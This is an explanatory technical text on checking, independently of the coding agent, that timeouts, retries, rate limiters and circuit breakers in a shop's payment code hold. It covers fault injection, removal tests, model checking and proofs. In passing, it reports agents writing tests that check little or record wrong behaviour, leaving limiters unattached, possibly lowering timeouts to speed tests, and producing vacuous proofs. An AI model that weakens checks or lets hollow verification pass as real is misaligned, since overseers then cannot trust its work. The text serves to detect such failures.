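Tests written by agents often check very little. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five coding agents. In 80.2% of these changes, the new lines had no explicit checks or only weak ones, such as confirming that a function returned something without comparing it with the right answer. Newly created files are a fairer sample, because a change to an existing file may add to tests that already have good checks. The share of new files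 with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from before August 2025, so current agents may do better.

A strong check can also check for the wrong result. Banik and colleagues cite experiments in which checks written by language models often recorded what a program did instead of what it should do. If the checkout marked an order as paid after a timeout, such a test would check for "paid" and pass. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are also more likely than other contributors to add mocks. These are stand-ins for real components, like the provider that answers instantly and hides a missing timeout.

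The methods below use evidence that is independent of the agent, meaning that the agent could not have edited it and that it does not depend on how the agent interpreted the task. For the shop, this evidence consists of the policy its operators approved, any fake provider they write themselves, and the real provider's records of calls and charges.

| Method | What a good result shows | What can still be wrong |
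|---|---|---|
| Static check, which reads the code without running it | the shop's own files contain no obvious way around the monitor | the limit's value, and calls that the check cannot recognise |
| Fault injection, which causes failures on purpose | the limit held under the faults that somebody tried | faults and timings that nobody tried |
| Removal test | a test would notice if the limit disappeared | limits that nobody listed |
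| Model checking | the design is correct in every order of events that the model allows | the code may differ from the design |
| Proof about the code | the code does what the proof states, for every input | the statement may be too weak, or the code may not be in use |
| Checks in production | the limit works in the system that customers use | conditions that have not occurred yet |

### Searching for calls that skip the monitor

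The shop can require that only one file, `payments.py`, opens network connections. A short script can check this on every change, and the release system can refuse any change for which the script prints a line:

```python
import ast, pathlib

NETWORK = {"requests", "httpx", "urllib3", "socket", "provider"}

for path in pathlib.Path("shop").rglob("*.py"):
    if path.name == "payments.py":
        continue
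    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        names = []
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [item.name for item in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [node.module or ""]
        for name in names:
            if name.split(".")[0] in NETWORK:
                print(path, node.lineno, name)
```

The script would have found the fraud check if the agent had put it in another file. It would have missed the refunds, because the agent installed a new client library that is not on the list. The operators can instead list the packages they have approved and have the script report all others, but they would then have to review harmless packages too.

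The script reads only the shop's files, so it misses any connections that an approved package opens itself. It also misses code that loads a package under a name computed at run time, or that starts a separate program such as `curl`. And it does not check whether the calls inside `payments.py` have a timeout, or how long that timeout is.

The operators can cover several of these gaps with one network test. From inside the checkout's container, they try to connect directly to the provider. If the connection fails, no package in that container can use that route, whatever its name.

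Retries are harder to find in code than network calls. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) studied 70 reports of retry bugs in popular open-source Java systems and found no dedicated retry function in any of them. About 55% of the retries were simple loops. The rest worked through queues or step-by-step procedures, where the code that repeats the work may be in a different file from the code that failed.

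The researchers therefore built Wasabi, a tool that combines ordinary code analysis with a language model, GPT-4. The model checks each file for problems such as retrying without a pause or without a limit on attempts. It reported 139 problems, 79 of them real. A rule-based check looked for errors that a system retries nearly everywhere but not in a few places, or the reverse. It reported nine problems, eight of them real. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably raise fewer false alarms.

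### Making the provider fail

To inject faults, the operators replace the payment provider with a fake one that can fail on command. They send the checkout its usual 30 purchases a second, a tenth of them large enough to need a fraud check. Suppose the checkout allows each purchase one second in total for its calls and up to three attempts per call, its retry budget holds at most 50 tokens, and the proxy lets through at most 45 calls in any second. The operators then take a different measurement for each fault.

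| What the fake provider does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Accepts calls and never answers, for 60 seconds | about 30 slots are busy, every customer gets an error within about a second, no order becomes paid, and about six slots are busy again two seconds after the fault ends |
| Sends its answer one byte at a time, every 0.9 seconds | the same as for a hang |
| Returns a 503 error to every call, for 60 seconds | it receives at most 2,030 calls (33 a second and 50 retries) |
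| Refuses calls above 50 in any second, while 60 purchases arrive each second | it refuses nothing, it still receives close to 45 calls a second, and the checkout marks the orders that the proxy refused as unpaid |
| Charges the card but loses the reply | each order has at most one charge |

The slow answer needs its own test because a program with only a read timeout passes the first test but fails this one. In the third test, a checkout with a broken retry budget would send about 2,700 calls, as many as the proxy lets through. The fourth test also has a lower bound because a proxy set to 25 calls a second would cause no refusals at the provider either.

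A faulty checkout can pass these tests if the traffic is unrealistic or the test is too short. A test that sends one purchase at a time never occupies more than one slot. A test with 20 random orders has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of including no large order, in which case the fraud check never runs. With only the fraud check unwrapped, the slots take about 24 seconds to fill, so a 10-second test of whether customers can still open the basket would pass.

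The tests also need to check that the fault was active. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which used language models to generate faults in the cloud software OpenStack, lists this check among its requirements for realistic tests, along with representative traffic and pass criteria for the whole system. If a wrong setting sent the shop's test purchases to the provider's practice environment, the fake provider would receive no calls. The test with 503 errors would then pass because zero is below 2,030, and the test with lost replies would pass because the fake provider would have charged nobody twice. Both tests therefore also need to require a minimum number of calls to the fake provider.

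### Random faults that repeat

A test can also mix faults at random instead of simulating one total failure. The mild setting in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) makes 3% of tool calls time out, 5% fail temporarily and 1% hit a rate limit, along with some corrupted answers and operations that stop halfway. This mixture runs many error handlers in a short time, but it is a poor test of overload. If 3% of the shop's charges hung and the checkout had no timeout, the slots would take about 105 seconds to fill, so a one-minute test would miss the problem.

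Faults that look similar can need different responses. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classifies a 429 error as recoverable and a suspended account as unrecoverable, so a checkout that waits and retries passes the test with the 429 error but fails the one with the suspended account.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe an open-source framework for running agents on small language models. It includes a fault generator named ChaosMiddleware, which injects six faults:

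- network timeouts
- server errors with codes in the 500s
- 429 refusals
- slow responses
- partial responses
- malformed JSON (JSON is a common text format for data)

The generator takes a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and produces the same faults whenever it runs with the same seed, so a developer can reproduce a failure from the automatic tests. It can also test the framework's circuit breaker, retries, timeouts and cap on simultaneous calls. The paper's 13 benchmarks cover tool use, reasoning and memory, so they don't measure how many mistakes the generator finds. Because the generator is part of the framework, it can presumably disturb only the calls that pass through the framework, whereas a fake provider also affects calls that an agent sends by another route.

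In a busy service, a seed may not be enough to make the faults repeatable, because thirty purchases a second finish in a slightly different sequence each time. The fifth fault may hit a small order in one run and a large one in the next. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) avoids this by computing the seed for each possible fault partly from the task's identifier and the step within the task. The shop could use the order number in the same way. Two versions of the checkout would then face the same faults on the same orders, and any difference between them would be less likely to be due to chance.

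### What fault injection finds in retry code

Wasabi, the tool for retry bugs, also injects faults and needs no new tests. In the systems Stoica and colleagues examined, nearly 10% of the existing unit tests (tests of small parts of a program) ran code that could retry, but retries almost never happened because nothing failed. Wasabi reruns such a test and makes a chosen function raise an error, once in the first run and up to 100 times in the second.

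Injecting a single error tests whether the program cleans up properly before its second attempt, and injecting a long series tests whether the retries ever stop. Wasabi reports a missing retry cap if a program reaches 100 injected errors or runs for more than 15 minutes, and a missing pause if the program does not sleep between two attempts. It also reports a test that ends with a different error from the injected one, because the retry may have damaged something.

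Fault injection produced 63 reports, of which 42 were real bugs. The static checks had found 87 real bugs, including 20 of those 42, for a total of 109 in eight applications. Fault injection alone found 22 bugs, and the static checks alone found 67, many of them in code that no existing test reached. Wasabi's injected errors cannot show whether an error should be retried at all, and mistakes about that caused 36% of the retry bugs in the original 70 reports.

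The study also found that a team's own tests may not use its normal retry limits. In about 10% of the tests that covered retry code, developers had lowered the maximum number of retries to zero, one or two, presumably to save time. Wasabi restores the normal settings before running the tests. A coding agent could likewise lower the shop's timeout to make tests run faster.

### Removing the limit

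A passing test is evidence for a limit only if it would fail without the limit. In a removal test, someone disables the limit and reruns the tests, expecting at least one to fail. Measuring which lines the tests run can't replace this, since Banik and colleagues cite research in which even mature test suites ran far more code than they checked, with gaps of up to 51 percentage points.

To disable the shop's timeout, the operators should change `timeout=1.0` to an hour instead of deleting `charge_with_timeout`. The `checkout` function uses `charge_with_timeout`, so deleting it would crash every purchase, and the tests would fail for a reason unrelated to waiting.

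Only tests that start with a purchase should count, so the table shows only those that go through `checkout`. A function that nothing calls can have its own test that fails when the timeout is removed, which would make the limit seem to be in place.

| The program and its tests | Result with the timeout | Result with the timeout disabled |
|---|---|---|
| `checkout` uses the timeout, and a test makes the provider hang | pass | fail |
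| `checkout` uses the timeout, and the fake provider always answers at once | pass | pass |
| Nothing calls the timeout function, and the fake provider always answers at once | pass | pass |
| Nothing calls the timeout function, and a test makes the provider hang | fail | fail |

If the tests pass both with and without the limit, either no test covers the limit or the limit is not connected. Testing against a provider that hangs then shows which is true. The same procedure would have exposed the rate limiters that agents wrote but never attached in DryRun's experiment, because 20 rapid logins would have produced the same result with or without the limiter.

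Limits that back each other up need more careful testing. If the checkout has a one-second timeout and the proxy has a three-second limit, disabling the checkout's timeout during a hang raises the number of busy slots from 30 to at least 90, but the shop keeps working. A test that expects about 30 busy slots would detect the missing timeout, while one that checks only whether the shop works would not. Disabling the proxy's limit alone changes nothing, because the checkout always times out first. The operators therefore have to test the proxy with a small program that has no timeout.

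If the shop has ten limits and each test takes a minute, testing them all takes about ten minutes, which is short enough to repeat before every release. The operators should keep the list of limits themselves, based on the written policy, because an agent that missed a limit would also leave it off the list. Wu found the 67 empty rule checks in a similar way, by breaking a rule on purpose.

### Model checking a circuit breaker

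Fault injection covers only the orders of events that happen to occur during a test, and some mistakes need a rare one. A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of a system and works through every state the system can reach. A circuit breaker suits this method because it has only three states (closed, open and half-open). Its designers would want at least these properties:

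- While the breaker is open, no call goes to the provider.
- While it is half-open, no more than the permitted number of test calls go out.
- After the provider recovers, the breaker eventually closes.

The last property is not a safety property, so a monitor can never tell from a single run that a breaker has violated it. A model checker can find a violation by searching for a cycle that never includes the closed state, because a model with a finite number of states can run forever only by repeating some of them.

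Hakamian, Klinaku and colleagues, in *Planning for Software System Recovery by Knowing Design Limitations of Cloud-native Patterns*, described the breaker in TLA+, a language for specifying systems as states and steps. Their model had two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, and permitted one test call in the half-open state. Within seconds, the checker found a run with two:

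1. While the breaker is closed, the first thread gets permission to call and then pauses before it sends anything.
2. The breaker opens, and later becomes half-open.
3. The second thread gets permission for the test call.
4. Both threads send their calls.

A related fault can occur when two copies of the shop's proxy share one breaker. Both check that ten seconds have passed and that no test call is under way, then both send one before either has recorded it. Checking and recording in a single step that cannot be interrupted prevents this, as with the shared rate counter.

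Hakamian and colleagues kept the design and weakened the requirement to what it does guarantee, which is a limit of the permitted number of calls plus one for every thread. With 100 worker slots, the limit during recovery would be 101 calls instead of one. The shop is unlikely to come near that number, because a worker would have to pause for the whole ten seconds that the breaker stays open. An ordinary model checker shows what is possible but not how likely it is. *Model-Based Analysis* uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to quantify the effects of retries and circuit breakers.

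The researchers also tried the idea on Hystrix, a breaker library, in front of a database. At 12 requests a second, the database's queue emptied whenever the breaker opened. Above 50 a second, the queue usually still held work while the breaker was open. These results fit the model, but the experiment did not count calls in the half-open state, and heavier traffic may just have left more work to finish.

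Bug reports for Resilience4j, a popular Java library, are more direct evidence that such mistakes reach real code. Lightrun's *In extreme concurrent situation permittedNumberOfCallsInHalfOpenState isn't working properly* reproduces a report in which a breaker set to permit one test call sent more than one under heavy load. Lightrun's *CircuitBreaker will stuck in HALF_OPEN when the last request throw ignored exception* reproduces a report of a breaker that got stuck half-open and refused every call. Developers can tell the library to ignore certain errors, and when the last test call ended in one of these, the breaker neither counted the result nor allowed another test.

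The shop would sensibly ignore declined cards, because they don't show whether the provider is working. With that bug, one declined card at the wrong moment would stop all sales until somebody restarted the program. A fault-injection test would find this only if it used a declined card for that call. A model checker would find it by trying every outcome at every step, provided someone had thought to include ignored errors in the model.

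### Proving the limiter's code

A model may be correct when the program is not, so some tools check the program itself. Firecracker, the software that runs the small virtual machines behind AWS Lambda, uses a token bucket to keep one machine from crowding out its neighbours. *Using Kani to Validate Security Boundaries in AWS Firecracker* (2023) describes a proof about that bucket in Kani, a checker for Rust programs. The proof starts with any possible bucket, rather than a specific one as a test would, and shows that the bucket is still valid after the refill function runs. To be valid, a bucket must hold no more tokens than its capacity, among other conditions.

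According to *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), such proofs run on every change to Firecracker's code. This is useful when a coding agent makes the changes, because a proof covers inputs that neither the agent nor a reviewer considered.

Proofs about rate limiters rely on assumptions about time. The Firecracker proof replaces the operating system's clock with a stand-in, so it applies only to clocks that behave like the stand-in. The bound on the shop's token bucket, b + rT, assumes that the clock runs steadily forwards. Suppose the bucket has r = 40 and b = 10 and uses the ordinary time of day, which computers sometimes correct. If a correction moves the clock forward by ten seconds, the bucket refills at once, and up to 60 calls can go out within a second, exceeding the provider's cap of 50. If the clock moves back by ten seconds, the refill line subtracts 400 tokens, and the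 limiter refuses every call for about ten seconds. The shop then loses about 300 purchases without breaking any upper limit. Using a clock that only counts forwards, which most languages provide, prevents both problems.

Proving that one bucket is correct also does not prove that the shop uses it correctly. Four proxies that each run the proven code with their own bucket together allow four times the limit, and the code does not limit a refund call that skips the proxy.

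Even a proven statement can be weaker than it sounds. Delmas and colleagues verify a function in Firecracker's rate limiter that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Checking every 64-bit input by following the loop step by step did not finish within an hour. A cleverer proof finished in about half a second, but the only thing it proves about the function's result is that it is greater than zero, which would also be true of a function that always returned 1. The solver could not prove the fuller statement automatically. A false assumption is worse, because it excludes every real case and makes any claim provable. Delmas and colleagues advise reviewing assumptions as carefully as code.

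### Proofs that AI models write

Coding agents can now write proofs along with programs. The proof checker is independent of the agent, but the statement being proved may not be. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) rebuilt a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On 164 simple programming problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be, and only 1.9% tied the result to a definition in the specification.

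The 1.9% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a program can state a meaningful requirement without referring to a separate definition. The method's prompt also did not ask for such statements, so the checker was right to accept the programs. It had proved properties such as "this loop ends", so "99.1% verified" did not mean "99.1% correct".

The team's own, stricter system requires every proof to refer to a definition. Of the programs it verified, 11.5% still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. In an example from the paper, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the definition requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. For the shop's limiter, a definition requiring "at most 45 calls between two ticks of the clock" would be just as easy to prove, and would still allow 90 calls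 in a fifth of a second.

Such proofs normally don't cover time or memory use, so a rate limiter could be proved correct and still take half a second to decide whether to allow each call. *AxDafny* (2026) found that it is still hard to generate verified code that also meets the resource limits of programming contests.

Agents also have trouble with larger projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects that required both code and proofs of 2,705 specifications. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. People had reviewed the specifications, but allowing proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, or that the reference code was wrong, exposed several hidden errors. A rate limiter is much smaller than most of these projects, so an agent could plausibly prove one correct today. The operators would still have to read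 the few lines that state what the agent proved.

### Checks on the running shop

Some failures appear only in the deployed system, for example when an operator releases a new proxy with an old configuration file. Counting refused calls helps to find them. SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker*, the manual for a Java library, describes a counter that records whether each call succeeded, failed or was refused by the breaker. After a two-second hang at the provider, the counter would show about 40 failures and 300 refusals, so the operators could see that the breaker had prevented far more sales than the hang had.

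A count of zero refusals is harder to interpret, because the proxy's limit of 45 calls a second should refuse almost nothing on an ordinary day and would also refuse nothing if nobody had switched it on. Comparing the proxy's call count with the provider's records can help show whether calls are bypassing the proxy. At 34 calls a second, the proxy should count about 2.94 million calls a day. If the provider lists 3 million, about 60,000 calls a day are reaching it by another route.

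Breaching a limit on purpose shows more clearly whether it holds. Once a minute, the operators can send a test purchase that the proxy directs to a fake provider that never responds. The purchase should end with an error after one second, and it occupies only one of the 100 slots. Breaching the rate limit is more disruptive because the test calls use up real capacity. If the operators send 60 calls at once during a quiet hour, when ordinary traffic is five calls a second, the proxy should refuse at least 15 of them, but for about a second it may also refuse a few customers.

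Gradual release limits the damage from a bad version, but it rarely reveals a missing timeout, because the provider would have to hang during the release. The operators can combine it with fault injection by giving the new version 1% of the traffic and making the provider appear to hang, for that version only, for one minute. A working timeout keeps the new version to at most one busy slot, while a missing timeout leaves 18 purchases stuck by the end of the minute. Either way, about 18 customers cannot pay, compared with 1,800 in a minute of full outage.

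Netflix made experiments on live systems routine. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers so that engineers would design services to survive the loss. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) gives the need to test timeouts, retries and fallbacks as a key reason Netflix later built its testing platform. A fallback is a sensible default for when a service fails. Payments have none, so customers in the shop's experiment would get an error. Chaos Monkey ran only during working hours, when engineers could respond quickly. The shop would need to do the same so that engineers could end its experiment early if more than 1% of customers began to see errors.
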